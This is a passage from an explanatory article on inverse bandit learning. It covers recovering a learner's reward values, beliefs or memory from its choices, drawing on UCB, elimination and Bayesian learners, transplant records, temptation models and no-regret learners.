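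Suppose *T* is 10,000, and at the switching round the learner has pulled the worse arm 60 times and the favourite 3,000 times. The widths are 0.554 and 0.078, so the estimated gap is 0.476. After one more pull the worse arm's width is 0.550, which makes the lower limit 0.471. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that pull can have changed the worse arm's average by at most 1/61, or 0.016. The observer can therefore infer, without seeing any rewards, that the difference between the two averages just before the switch was between 0.455 and 0.476, a range of about 0.02.

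The observer inherits a larger error from the learner's own experience. The learner's average for the worse arm is based on 60 rewards, and if each is 1 or 0, that average is typically off by up to 0.065. The averages are also biased, because a learner that has had bad luck with an arm tends to avoid it and so doesn't collect the rewards that would correct its average. Most of the technical work in Guo and colleagues' proof is showing that the learner has pulled both arms often enough by the switching round for these errors to be small.

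The example also shows why no single constant $C_0$ could have corrected the simpler formula. $C_0$ would have to be 1.21 to get 0.476 from 60 pulls. An arm with a gap of 0.1 would have had about 580 pulls when the favourite had 3,000, and would need a $C_0$ of 0.79. The two values differ because subtracting the favourite's width removes a seventh of the first arm's width but nearly half of the second's.

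An observer who knows the learner's rule can still use pull counts, and the switching-round estimator is built from two of them. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) derives a precise, non-random description of how often a UCB learner pulls each arm. The simple formula fails because it uses the counts without accounting for the rule that produced them.

### Learners that eliminate arms

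Guo and colleagues give a simpler estimator for a learner that uses successive arm elimination. This learner pulls every surviving arm once in each round and permanently drops an arm when its average falls at least two widths below the highest average.

The estimated gap is twice the arm's width at its last pull. Similar bounds justify this estimate. One pull earlier, the arm was still in play, so the averages differed by less than two widths. After the last pull, they differed by at least two widths. Surviving arms always have the same number of pulls, so the observer needs only one width and doesn't have to look for a return to the favourite.

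With *T* at 10,000, an eliminating learner would drop an arm with a gap of 0.476 after about 325 pulls, whereas the UCB learner in the example had stopped at about 60. The extra pulls reduce the eliminating learner's reward but give an observer a better estimate of the gap. The typical error in the difference between the two averages is at most 0.039, compared with 0.065 for the UCB learner.

### When the observer has the wrong bonus

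Both estimators need the formula for the width. If the observer assumes half the true bonus, both widths in the UCB example halve, to 0.277 and 0.039, and the estimated gap falls from 0.476 to 0.238. Every other arm's estimated gap also halves, so the ratios between gaps stay the same. An observer who does not know the size of the bonus can therefore still conclude that one arm is twice as far behind the best as another. Guo and colleagues consider this sufficient for many applications.

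The formula above sets α to 0, where α controls the extra exploration in the bonus. At α = 0.25 and *T* = 10,000, the widths are 1.98 times as large, so an observer who assumes α is 0 will underestimate every gap by almost half. A wrong *T* matters less. If the learner planned for 100,000 rounds and the observer assumes 10,000, the estimates will be about 11% too small.

Whether the observer could also infer the size of the bonus from the choices is a separate problem.

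### How accurate the observer can be

Suppose an arm gives a reward either 30% or 34% of the time and the learner pulls it 60 times. That is too few pulls to tell the two cases apart reliably, so the learner will behave much the same in both. An observer who sees only that behaviour must misestimate the reward rate by a few hundredths in at least one case.

Guo and colleagues turn this reasoning into a lower bound for rewards of 1 or 0 whose averages lie between 1/4 and 3/4. For any learner, any inferior arm and any method of estimation, there are two bandits that differ only in that arm's average, and in at least one of them the expected error satisfies

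$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat{\mu}_i - \mu_i| \;\ge\; \frac{1}{16}\,\min\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n_{i,T}]}},\, 1\right)$$

For 60 expected pulls, the bound is only 0.008, well below the error we should expect in practice. The result is useful for its rate. The observer needs four times as many pulls of the arm to halve the error. The bound applies even to an observer who sees every reward.

Their upper bound nearly matches it. With *K* arms, both estimators have an expected error of at most

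$$C \sqrt{\frac{\log\!\left(\mathbb{E}[n_{i,T}]\sqrt{K}\right)}{\mathbb{E}[n_{i,T}]}}$$

where *C* is a fixed constant. Someone who had the rewards and averaged them would have an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so not seeing the rewards costs the observer at most a logarithmic factor. According to Guo and colleagues, earlier work on learning from an improving demonstrator needed many demonstrations and gave no guarantees for a finite amount of data, whereas theirs needs one.

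The paper does not give a value for *C*, so the theorem does not provide error bars for a particular record. The theorem requires a record long enough that the most-pulled arm is the best one with high probability. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and α = 0, this condition holds only for gaps of at least 0.243.

A more serious difficulty is that good learners very rarely pull bad arms. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) point out in *Learning from a Bandit Learner* that when the number of such pulls grows only with log *T*, the lower bound on the error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\log T}$. Halving the error then requires quadrupling log *T*, so a record of 10,000 rounds would have to grow to $10^{16}$. The error falls much faster if the learner explores more than it needs to. At α = 0.25, the same record would have to grow to only about 1.9 million rounds to halve the error.

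With two arms, the same trade-off can be written in terms of the learner's regret $R_T$. The learner pulls the worse arm $R_T/\Delta$ times, so the observer's error is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta}{R_T}}$$

apart from the logarithmic factor. For a given gap, the observer's error halves when the learner loses four times as much reward. Raising α from 0 to 0.25 at 10,000 rounds does roughly this, since the learner then pulls the worse arm nearly four times as often. With more than two arms, total regret is no longer enough to predict the error for each arm, because it doesn't show how the pulls were divided among the inferior ones.

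### Simulated learners and battery tests

Guo and colleagues tested the trade-off on a UCB learner with two arms that paid 1 and 0.5 on average, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. They ran the learner for between 500 and 5,000 rounds with α values of 0.15 and 0.25, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The learner with the higher α had more regret, and its observer had a smaller error. On a logarithmic plot of squared error against regret, the results for both values of α fell on the same line, with a slope very close to −1. This matches the formula, which predicts that the squared error is proportional to $1/R_T$. Learners that eliminate arms gave similar results over 250 runs.

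In a second simulation with four arms, which paid 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the absolute error of the estimates was larger for arms with larger gaps. The learner gives up on a very bad arm early, so the observer has little data on it. Since the number of pulls is proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, the error should grow roughly in proportion to the gap, which would make it about the same percentage of the gap for every arm.

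They also let the gap shrink at two different rates as the record got longer. At the faster rate, the gap would be only 0.014 at 5,000 rounds. The error fell in both cases, and fell faster when the gap shrank faster, but a small absolute error is easy to achieve when the true gap is close to zero.

The battery test used data from Attia and colleagues (2020) on 224 protocols for charging a battery, each of which leads to a different average lifetime. Guo and colleagues treated each protocol as an arm and the battery's lifetime as the reward, and fitted a Gaussian distribution to each protocol using both real experiments and physical simulations. They then ran a UCB learner on these distributions and tried to recover the average lifetimes from its choices, averaging over 250 runs. With 20 protocols, the estimates improved as the record of choices got longer.

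They also compared two temperature regimes with four protocols each. Average lifetimes in the data ranged only from 901 to 962 in the first regime, and from 573 to 1,208 in the second. For a protocol with a similar lifetime in both regimes, the gap and the observer's error were smaller in the first.

These tests show that the estimator works on realistic reward distributions when the observer knows the learner's rule. They don't show that it works on real laboratory records, because the researchers generated the choices themselves with a known version of UCB. In one of the additional battery tests, the records were also 25,000 to 70,000 rounds long, and a real laboratory would be unlikely to wear out that many batteries.

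Another test used measurements of how switching off single genes in fruit-fly cells affects the growth of the influenza virus. The researchers drew sets of 100, 200 and 400 genes from 12,979 and included one particular gene in every set. The error for that gene hardly changed as the sets grew. This agrees with the upper bound, where the number of arms appears only inside a logarithm.

### Arms that share features

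A film service with thousands of titles, too many to learn about separately, can describe each film by *d* features and assume that a viewer's enjoyment is a weighted sum of them. This is a linear bandit. The learner needs to find only *d* weights, and it uses the reward from one film to update its estimates for all the others. The observer wants to recover the same weights.

The switching-round estimator does not work here because it assumes that pulling one arm leaves the other arms' averages unchanged. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) gives a different method for a learner that uses phased elimination. In phase ℓ, this learner sets a tolerance of $2^{-\ell}$ and pulls selected surviving arms often enough to estimate every survivor's reward to within this tolerance. It then drops the arms whose estimated reward is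 more than twice the tolerance below the best estimate. Each new phase halves the tolerance, so it needs roughly four times as many pulls as the previous one.

An arm that the learner drops in the last phase must have a small gap, or the learner would have dropped it earlier. The gap also cannot be much smaller than the final tolerance, or the arm would probably have survived. The observer can therefore assign all these arms the same estimated reward, a little below the best arm's, and be wrong by only a few times the tolerance. The observer then chooses *d* of these arms and finds the weights that best fit their estimated rewards. The feature vectors of the chosen arms must point in well-separated directions, because otherwise small errors in the rewards would become large errors in the weights.

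With *T* rounds, the relative error in the weights is of order

$$T^{-\frac{\omega - 1}{2\omega}}$$

where ω is a number above 1 that describes the geometry of the arms around the best one. If ω is 2, the error falls as $T^{-1/4}$, so a record 16 times as long halves it. As ω grows, the rate approaches $T^{-1/2}$, which is the best that Guha and colleagues' own lower bound allows. This is far better than $1/\sqrt{\log T}$. When arms are unrelated, the many pulls of good arms contain no information about the bad ones, whereas here the same weights determine every reward, so the observer can learn them from arms that are nearly as good as the best.

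The assumptions are demanding, because the observer must know the best arm, its value and the set of surviving arms in each phase, and there must be enough arms in suitable positions. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that phased elimination is less popular in practice than the linear versions of UCB and Thompson sampling, and they list their reliance on it as a fundamental limitation.

In simulations with 4,000 arms and 100 trials per setting, the error fell with slopes between about −0.41 and −0.49 on logarithmic axes, close to the ideal of −0.5. More features made the problem harder. For arms spread over an ordinary sphere, the relative error was 1% with three features and 28% with eight. With eight features, the learner's own final estimate was off by 114%, so the observer did better than the learner. One likely reason is that the observer, unlike the learner, knew the best arm and its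 value from the start.

The researchers also used real film ratings to fit features for 4,000 films and weights for 6,000 users. They then ran phased elimination on the fitted weights of ten of those users. The average error in recovering the weights was 29% with two features and 50% with eight. As in the battery test, the tastes came from data, but an algorithm made all the choices.

### Learners that choose at random

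A UCB learner always takes the arm with the higher score, so each choice yields a firm inequality. Guo and colleagues left learners that randomise as an open problem, which matters because people are known to vary their choices at random. Petriconi and colleagues address this problem for learners similar to Thompson sampling, but they estimate the value gaps that the learner currently believes in, which may differ from the true ones.

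In the class of learners they study, the probability of choosing arm *a* is

$$q_a = v\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \kappa}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

where $\mu_a$ is the learner's estimate for the arm, $\sigma_a$ is its uncertainty, *v* is a known curve that rises from 0 to 1, and κ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With Gaussian rewards, an observer who knows the noise and the spread of the learner's prior can calculate every $\sigma_a$ from the pulls. If it also knows the choice probabilities, it can run the formula backwards. The threshold is the same for all arms, so it cancels when the observer subtracts one arm's estimate from another's.

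For example, suppose that there are two arms, that *v* is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and that the learner's uncertainty is 0.1 for its favourite arm and 0.2 for the other. If the learner chooses its favourite 70% of the time, it believes the arms' values differ by 0.157. An observer who puts that probability at 70.9% would estimate a difference of 0.165, which is close. If the learner chooses its favourite 99% of the time, the difference is 0.70, but an observer who makes the same 0.9-point error and puts the probability at 99.9% would estimate 0.93. The estimate is worse because very different beliefs lead to almost the same behaviour once the learner has nearly settled on an arm. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the learner still had a substantial chance of choosing either arm.

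The observer must also estimate the learner's choice probabilities, which a single choice does not reveal. One solution is to watch a learner that updates its beliefs only after a batch of choices, so its probabilities stay fixed within each batch. With four arms and 20 batches of 1,000 choices, Petriconi and colleagues' formula guarantees with 95% confidence that every estimated probability is within 0.064 of the true one. Longer batches make the estimates more precise but slow the learning, because the learner waits longer to use what it has seen.

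## Recovering values from a Bayesian learner

An observer can calculate a UCB1 learner's bonus from the record of choices. But a Bayesian learner acts on beliefs, which depend on a prior the observer usually doesn't know and on rewards the observer didn't see. If the woman in the canteen gives up soup after one bowl, the bowl may have been awful, or it may have been passable and she may already have expected little of canteen soup.

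The observer can't tell which of these histories took place, so it has to average over all of them. Write $\theta$ for the true average rewards of the arms, $b_1$ for the learner's starting belief, and $a_t$ and $r_t$ for its choice and its reward in round *t*. The probability of the whole record of choices is then

$$P(a_{1:T} \mid \theta, b_1) = \sum_{r_{1:T}} \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid b_t)\, P(r_t \mid \theta, a_t)$$

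where $b_{t+1}$ is the belief that the learner reaches from $b_t$ after receiving $r_t$ from $a_t$. For one possible series of rewards, the observer updates the belief round by round as the learner would have, and multiplies together the probabilities of the choices that the learner actually made. It weights the result by how probable $\theta$ makes those rewards, and then adds up the results for every possible series. The learner's choice rule enters through $P(a_t \mid b_t)$.

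If each pull of an arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, twenty pulls can produce 1,048,576 different reward sequences. Accounting for all of them is feasible because the learner's belief depends only on its tallies of successes and failures, so many sequences lead to the same belief. When rewards are continuous and arms share features, researchers usually sample a few thousand plausible sequences and average over them.

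### An arm the learner never tries

Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.5 and the learner knows this. Arm B gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the learner's prior for the probability of a 1 is Beta(0.4, 0.6), which has a mean of 0.4 and carries as much weight as one observed pull.

A greedy Bayesian that expects 0.5 from A and 0.4 from B takes A. This teaches it nothing about B, so it faces the same comparison in the next round and never tries B, even if B pays nine times in ten. Its record of choices has probability 1 whatever B is worth, so after a thousand rounds the observer knows no more about B than at the start.

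A planner takes into account that a success would raise its estimate of B. With two pulls left, it expects a reward of 0.4 from pulling B first. If that pull succeeds, its estimate of B's mean rises to 0.7 and it pulls B again. Otherwise, it goes back to A. The expected total is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.98. Two pulls of A give 1.00, so the planner also chooses A.

With three pulls left, it has longer to profit from good news. After a success, the best plan for the remaining two pulls is worth 1.41, and after a failure it is worth 1.00. Trying B is therefore worth 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.41 + 0.6 × 1.00 = 1.564, against 1.5 for staying with A, and the planner tries it. If *p* is B's true success rate, the probabilities of the possible records are:

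| Three pulls | Greedy Bayesian | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, A | 0 | 1 − *p* |
| B, B, A | 0 | *p*(1 − *p*) |
| B, B, B | 0 | *p*² |

An observer who knows the planner's prior can infer its rewards from its choices. If the planner pulls B twice and then A, B gave a reward the first time and none the second. An observer who started with a uniform prior over *p* would then estimate *p* as 0.5. The estimate would be 0.75 if the planner had pulled B three times, and 1/3 if it had pulled B only once.

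A UCB1 learner always tries B, because its rule requires pulling every arm once. The two bonuses are then equal, so its third pull is B if B gave a reward and A if it didn't. A learner using Thompson sampling will soon try B too. Its draw for B exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.38, so the chance of it choosing A ten times in a row is below 1%.

If a Bayesian learner avoids B, the observer therefore learns something about the learner's prior and how far ahead it plans, but nothing yet about what B is worth. The prior and the planning horizon are hard to separate. Suppose the observer knows that the prior carries as much weight as one pull but doesn't know its mean. Avoiding B then shows that the mean is at most 0.5 if the learner is greedy, 0.414 if it plans over two pulls, and 0.363 if it plans over three.

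People also leave options untried. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig ran an online experiment in which participants chose among fictitious goods. The experimenters set each good's value to the participants, who started with only rough guesses. The participants eventually learned most of these values, but they more often failed to learn the values of goods with low initial guesses. They also sampled new goods less as time went on.

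*Preference Discovery*, which presents a theory of the same problem, predicts that impatient or short-lived people will learn less about their tastes, because trying something new means giving up something familiar. It also predicts that people become more pessimistic about the goods they haven't tried. This makes sense because people try the goods they overrate and correct the mistake, but leave the goods they underrate untried.

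### Inverse contextual bandits

In the example, the observer knew the learner's prior. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) uses the learner's choices to estimate the prior, the true rewards and how the learner's beliefs changed over time. The paper applies this method to liver transplantation, where someone has to choose a recipient from the waiting list when a donor liver becomes available. Medical opinion about how to choose has changed several times over the decades.

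This is a contextual bandit, in which the options change from round to round and each comes with a description, called its context. Here the context consists of facts such as the patient's age and blood tests. As in the film example, the reward is a weighted sum of the features plus Gaussian noise, and the learner doesn't know the weights. The problem of the untried arm is less severe, because a learner that avoids one patient still learns about her features from other patients.

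The learner holds a Gaussian belief about the weights. In each round it draws one set of weights from this belief, uses them to score the patients, and chooses a patient by applying a softmax to the scores, so it combines Thompson sampling with Boltzmann noise. It then receives a private reward and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. The observer sees the patients and the choices, and must also know or assume the size of the reward noise and the softmax parameter.

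The observer could estimate any of the unknown quantities quite easily if it knew the others. Hüyük and colleagues' algorithm therefore alternates between them:

1. Guess the true weights and the learner's starting belief.
2. Sample a complete series of rewards that fits these guesses and the current version of the learner's draws.
3. Use these rewards to calculate the learner's belief in every round, and sample new draws from those beliefs, favouring draws that make the actual choices more probable.
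4. After many repetitions of steps 2 and 3, adjust the two guesses so that the sampled histories become more probable, and start again from step 2.

In their experiments, Hüyük and colleagues discarded the first 1,000 samples, kept the next 1,000, and repeated the whole cycle 100 times. The algorithm can recover weights that the learner has not finished learning. The hidden rewards depend on the true weights, so they move the learner's belief towards the truth, and the observer can tell from the learner's choices which way the belief is moving. Hüyük and colleagues note that the same approach would work with a UCB-based model in place of the Bayesian update.

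The test of the new method used simulated learners that chose among real patients over 500 donor arrivals. The true weights came from a regression on transplant patients' survival times. Giving all eight features equal weight produced a total error of 0.477. Ordinary Bayesian IRL assumes that the agent knows the true weights throughout. For a learner that used Thompson sampling, it had an error of 0.224, compared with 0.149 for the new method. For a greedy learner, the errors were 0.266 and 0.141. These averages come from only five runs, and the results of ordinary IRL varied so much between runs (its standard error for the greedy learner was 0.18) that the size of the new method's advantage is uncertain.

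For an "optimistic" learner, which adds an exploration bonus, the error was 0.148, although the observer's model has no such bonus. The optimistic learner's results were close to the greedy learner's under every method tested, which suggests that its bonus was too small to change many choices. The result is therefore weak evidence that the difference between UCB and Thompson sampling doesn't matter.

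Another test compared the new method, which links the learner's beliefs across rounds, with cutting the record into pieces and applying ordinary IRL to each. With five pieces, the average error in estimating the Thompson sampler's beliefs was 0.369, compared with 0.206 for ordinary IRL on the whole record and 0.140 for the new method. Cutting up the record did worst because each piece contains too few choices to give a good estimate.

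#### Dropping the Bayesian update

Real doctors may not update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Hüyük and colleagues therefore offer a second version of their method that assumes only that beliefs change gradually. It treats the weights that guide the choices as a random walk in which large jumps from one round to the next are improbable, then samples paths that fit the record.

This version no longer estimates the true weights, because without an update rule the observer has no reason to think the beliefs are moving towards the truth and can't tell where they would end up. The method recovers what the learner seemed to care about in each year, but not what it would have cared about if it had known more. It was more accurate than the Bayesian version for simulated agents whose preferences followed a fixed schedule. For an agent that switched abruptly from equal weights to the true ones, its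 error in the beliefs was 0.150, compared with 0.234 for the Bayesian version.

#### Thirty thousand transplants

Hüyük and colleagues applied the second version to the American transplant network's records of 308,912 patients from 1995 to 2020. Removing children, patients who never received a liver, and incomplete records left 31,059 transplants. They sampled 2,500 of these and compared each recipient with two other patients who were on the waiting list when the liver arrived.

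In 2000, creatinine and INR, two blood measurements, were the least important of the eight features. Both became much more important in the following years, lost some of that importance towards the end of the decade, and regained it after 2015. The algorithm was given no information about policy, but these changes match the policy history. In 2002 the network introduced the MELD score, which rates the severity of liver disease and gives most weight to these two measurements. Doctors then increasingly used exceptions for conditions that the score doesn't reflect, such as liver cancer, and in 2015 the network capped these exceptions. Bilirubin, which is also part of the score, didn't become more important until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that its smaller weight in the score may explain the delay.

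The match is good evidence that the method can detect when the basis of a decision changes. It is weaker evidence about learning, because the largest change followed a new allocation rule, and people can comply with a rule without discovering anything about which patients benefit. The second version treats compliance and discovery alike. Hüyük and colleagues also chose not to use patients' survival as the reward, because they would have had to guess how much each outcome affects doctors' beliefs.

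Hüyük and colleagues also simulated such a rule change, in which doctors switched from waiting time to the MELD score and later back again. The new method's error was 0.308, compared with 0.310 for an existing method that looks for sudden changes and runs IRL between them, so it had no real advantage for abrupt changes of policy. They warn users to state their hypothesis before running the method, because explaining trends after finding them would not be a valid test. They also don't claim that the method identifies anyone's real intentions.

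### False beliefs and temptation

The learner in the first version of this method always reasons correctly from what it has seen. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, drop this assumption in a simpler setting. Their agent knows its own tastes, but it may give in to temptation or be wrong about the world, for instance about whether a restaurant is open.

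They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*. With *k* = 1 and steps of a day, the agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. It also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on the thirtieth day it will change its mind. A naive agent doesn't foresee this, while a sophisticated agent does and plans around it.

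Suppose Alice is naive, has *k* = 1, and sets out for a vegetarian café five steps away. Her route passes a donut shop three steps from the start. If the café is worth 10 to her and a donut 6, their discounted values at the start are 10/6 = 1.67 and 6/4 = 1.5, so she walks towards the café. At the door of the donut shop, the café's value is 10/3 = 3.33 and the donut's is 6, so she goes in. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She predicts that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

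Suppose an observer knows that Alice is naive, that *k* is 1 and that a donut is worth 6. The observer can infer that the café is worth more than 9, or she would not have set out for it, and less than 18, or she would have walked past the donuts. As with a UCB learner that switches arms, two choices made under different conditions give a lower and an upper bound on the value. An observer who assumed that Alice was near-optimal would have to attribute her path to noise, because another donut shop was closer to where she started.

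Without knowing any of this in advance, Evans and colleagues' observer considers combinations of the agent's beliefs, tastes, discount rate, noise and type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all), and calculates the probability of the observed path for each. Several combinations often fit. Beth's long route also passes a noodle shop, which in one scenario is closed. She may have been avoiding the donuts, or wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed. Her route suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she believed the shop was open, but it contains no evidence about noodles if she knew it was closed, just as the greedy learner's record contained none about arm B.

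Three experiments compared these inferences with people's. In the first, 120 people learned that the agent had accurate beliefs and saw it go to the vegetarian café twice. They then saw either Alice's route or Beth's and rated four explanations. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. In the second experiment, 31 people wrote explanations of Alice's route and 40 of Beth's, without any information about the agent's beliefs or past choices. Both people and the model now favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. Temptation explains these routes only if the agent's values lie in a narrow range.

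In the third experiment, 50 people saw the same agent choose donuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, because it took the long way round the one time it went there. Simply counting its choices would suggest that it preferred donuts. Of the human judges, 54% agreed with the model. With a margin of error of 7 points, this is compatible with an even split, so it shows only that people don't go by counting alone. The experiments measure agreement with human judges, not accuracy, because the routes did not come from real people whose tastes the researchers could check. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority for further work.

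### Rational agents with the wrong model

Neuroscientists face a related problem with animals, which often perform worse in experiments than an ideal agent would. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues (2020) assume that the animal acts as well as it can given its own model of the world, which may be wrong. They call this "rational but not optimal". Inverse rational control aims to find the internal model and the reward function that best explain the animal's actions.

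The test case is a virtual-reality task in which a "firefly" flashes briefly on the ground and an animal has to steer to that spot. There are no landmarks, so the animal must work out its position from the apparent movement of the ground. An animal that regularly stops short may overestimate its speed, or it may think that stopping nearby is good enough. A single trial can't tell these explanations apart, but many trials might, since an error about speed should matter more for distant fireflies.

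The observer knows the animal's position and actions but not what the animal perceived, so the observer has to average over possible perceptions, much as the observer of a bandit learner averages over possible rewards. The observer also needs to know how an agent with any given internal model would behave, and finding the best behaviour for each candidate from scratch would take too long. Kwon and colleagues therefore train one neural network in advance on the whole range of internal models, and the network takes the internal model's parameters as an input. The observer then samples 50 series of perceptions for a candidate model, calculates the beliefs that would follow, and adjusts the candidate's parameters to make the recorded actions more probable.

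The estimates came close to the true parameters, which included how strongly the agent thought its controls moved it and how it thought rewards worked. The estimates used 500 trials of 5 to 15 time steps each, a realistic number for an animal experiment. But the agents were simulated and belonged to the family of models the observer was considering, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on a real animal that reasons in some other way.

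Kwon and colleagues' agent doesn't learn during the record either. It constantly updates its beliefs about its position, but its model of how the world works stays fixed, however many fireflies it misses. Hüyük and colleagues consider an agent's beliefs about its current situation easier to infer than its beliefs about how the world rewards its actions, because the observer can often see everything the beliefs about its situation are based on. This advantage is smaller in the firefly task because the observer can't see the agent's perceptions.

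### Users who forget

These models all give the agent a perfect memory, which people don't have. *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* reports that a Bayesian learner that forgets and plans only partly ahead best described human choices in one bandit task. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model an agent whose memories decay. It chooses well given what it remembers, but its beliefs are based on degraded memories of what it saw.

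The simulated user walks through a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which of the two arms at the top leads to the reward. At every step, the user loses each memory of the object with probability θ (here the rate of forgetting, not rewards). The memory of a single look survives three steps with probability 0.22 if θ is 0.4, and 0.03 if θ is 0.7.

Zhu and colleagues trained users with different values of θ to do as well as they could. With perfect memory, the user looked once and went straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4, it looked at the object several times before leaving, and at θ = 0.7, it turned back to check again when it had forgotten. A user who forgot everything immediately guessed without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory would struggle to explain the repeated visits to the bottom room, except as noise or a liking for the room.

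To infer θ, the observer keeps a set of candidate values and, for each one, a set of simulations of what the user might remember at that moment. After each step, it gives more weight to the candidates whose simulated memories would have led to the user's actual move. The observer has access to what the user saw, so only the user's memory losses are hidden. Over 100 steps, the average error in θ fell to 0.0087, with 90% of the improvement coming by step 45. Similar values were hard to tell apart at first. When the true value was 0.4, 0.6 also seemed plausible for a time because users with either value behave similarly.

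Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could stay silent, remind the user of the object for a small penalty, or recommend a move for a larger one. It learned to leave users alone when θ was 0.3 or below and to remind them more often when θ was between 0.4 and 0.8. It recommended moves to users with a θ of 0.9 or more, who would forget a reminder at once. A wrong estimate could lead to the wrong help, because the same hesitation at the junction calls for different help depending on its cause.

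The users in these tests were simulated, and Zhu and colleagues consider their model of memory too simple for real people. Their observer is also given the maze's layout and the user's goal, so it infers the user's beliefs and memory but not the user's values. Without the goal, it might not be able to distinguish a user who kept returning to the bottom room out of forgetfulness from one who liked it there.

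## What can be inferred when the learning rule is only partly known

Someone who watches a colleague choose her lunch can't observe her exploration bonus or her prior. He might still assume something weaker, for instance that she loses less and less enjoyment to poor choices as the months go by. UCB, Thompson sampling and many other rules fit that assumption, so he doesn't have to pick one of them.

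Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the standard version of this assumption, which is that the learner is "no-regret". This means its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. For example, if total regret is √*T* after *T* rounds, the average is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

### Copying the last choice

An observer of a no-regret learner can find good options by guessing, in each round, that the best option is the one the learner chose in the round before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner's regret over *T* rounds is at most *f(T)*, then someone who acted on these guesses would lose at most 1 + *f(T)* in total. The first guess is made with no information and can lose at most 1. Each later guess repeats the learner's previous choice, so it loses the same amount the learner lost one round earlier.

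In the canteen, a program that copied the woman's order from the day before would lose the same 38 points over twenty lunches as she did, plus up to 5 for its guess on the first day. It never copies her last order, but that was curry, which lost no points. If the learner moves between situations, the observer copies its last choice in the same situation, and the bound includes the possible loss from one blind guess per situation.

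This guarantee holds for any no-regret learner, but the observer does no better than the learner. For example, an assistant that copies the learner's restaurant orders will never find a dish she hasn't ordered.

### Why low regret does not reveal the gaps

The observer can learn almost nothing from the same assumption about how much better the best option is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a learner that has two options and takes the first in every round. If both options are worth 0.5, the learner has no regret because its choice makes no difference. If the first is worth 1 and the second 0, it also has no regret, because it always takes the better one. The observer sees the same record in both cases, so any estimate of the gap between the options will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them, however long the observer watches.

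Fixing the sum of the rewards was enough to determine the overall level of enjoyment, but it doesn't distinguish these two sets of rewards, because both add up to 1. For similar reasons, the observer can't predict how often a Boltzmann chooser with the learner's tastes would take each option.

The learner in the proof goes straight to the best option without trying the other, and a rule that always took the first option would do badly whenever the second was better. Requiring low regret on every possible set of rewards would exclude that rule, but it still wouldn't reveal the gaps between rewards. In the paper's setting an option gives the same reward every time, so a learner can try each of *K* options once and then stay with the best. Its total regret is at most *K* − 1 whatever the rewards are, and its choices show which option is best but not by how much. When rewards are noisy, the choices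 of the explore-then-commit learner that Guo and colleagues describe don't show the gaps either, because it fixes the length of its exploration in advance.

If an observer knows a numerical upper bound on the learner's total regret, no option's gap can exceed that bound divided by the number of times the learner chose the option. Suppose the colleague knows that the woman lost at most 40 points over her twenty lunches. She ordered dumplings nine times, so they can be at most about 4.4 points worse than the best dish. She ordered soup four times, so its gap can be at most 10 points, which rules nothing out because the scale is only 10 points long. The bound on regret sets no lower limit on the gaps, since they could all be zero.

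This explains how the negative result fits with the accurate estimates that Guo and colleagues obtained for UCB. In the earlier example, a UCB learner switched away from the worse arm after 60 pulls, and the observer could narrow the gap between the two arms' average rewards to a range about 0.02 wide. An observer who knew only that regret would stay below 100 over the 10,000 rounds could conclude that the gap was at most 100/60, or about 1.67, which excludes nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Both observers see the same exploration, but only the first knows that this learner would have stopped sooner if the gap had been larger.

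### Values that fit low regret

An observer can infer more about what a learner values from its low regret when the observer knows what the learner's other options would have produced. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) studies advertisers who bid repeatedly for places next to search results. Only the advertiser knows how much a click is worth to it, but the company that runs the auctions can work out how many clicks a different bid would have brought and how much they would have cost.

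Suppose an advertiser's bids over a week brought 100 clicks for $100. A higher fixed bid would have brought 150 clicks for $200, and a lower one 60 clicks for $40. If the advertiser has no regret about the higher bid, the extra 50 clicks were worth at most the extra $100, so a click is worth at most $2. If it also has no regret about the lower bid, the 40 clicks it would have lost were worth at least the $60 it would have saved, so a click is worth at least $1.50.

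Real advertisers make mistakes while they learn, so the method allows for some regret. If the advertiser could have done up to $20 better, the range of possible values per click widens to $1–$2.40. Since the observer doesn't know the regret, the method gives a set of pairs, each made up of a value per click and an amount of regret that together fit the record. Nekipelov and colleagues applied this to data from Microsoft's search-advertising auctions.

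The method gives both upper and lower limits because a single unknown number, the value of a click, determines the reward of every bid. In the canteen, each dish has its own unknown value, so what the observer knows about the curry puts no lower limit on the value of the soup.

### Learners that never stop making mistakes

The observer can recover all the gaps if it replaces the assumption of low regret with a different one. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second model, the learner applies the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β to its current estimates of the rewards. The observer needs to assume only that these estimates, however the learner forms them, approach the truth fast enough for their average error over the whole record to shrink to zero.

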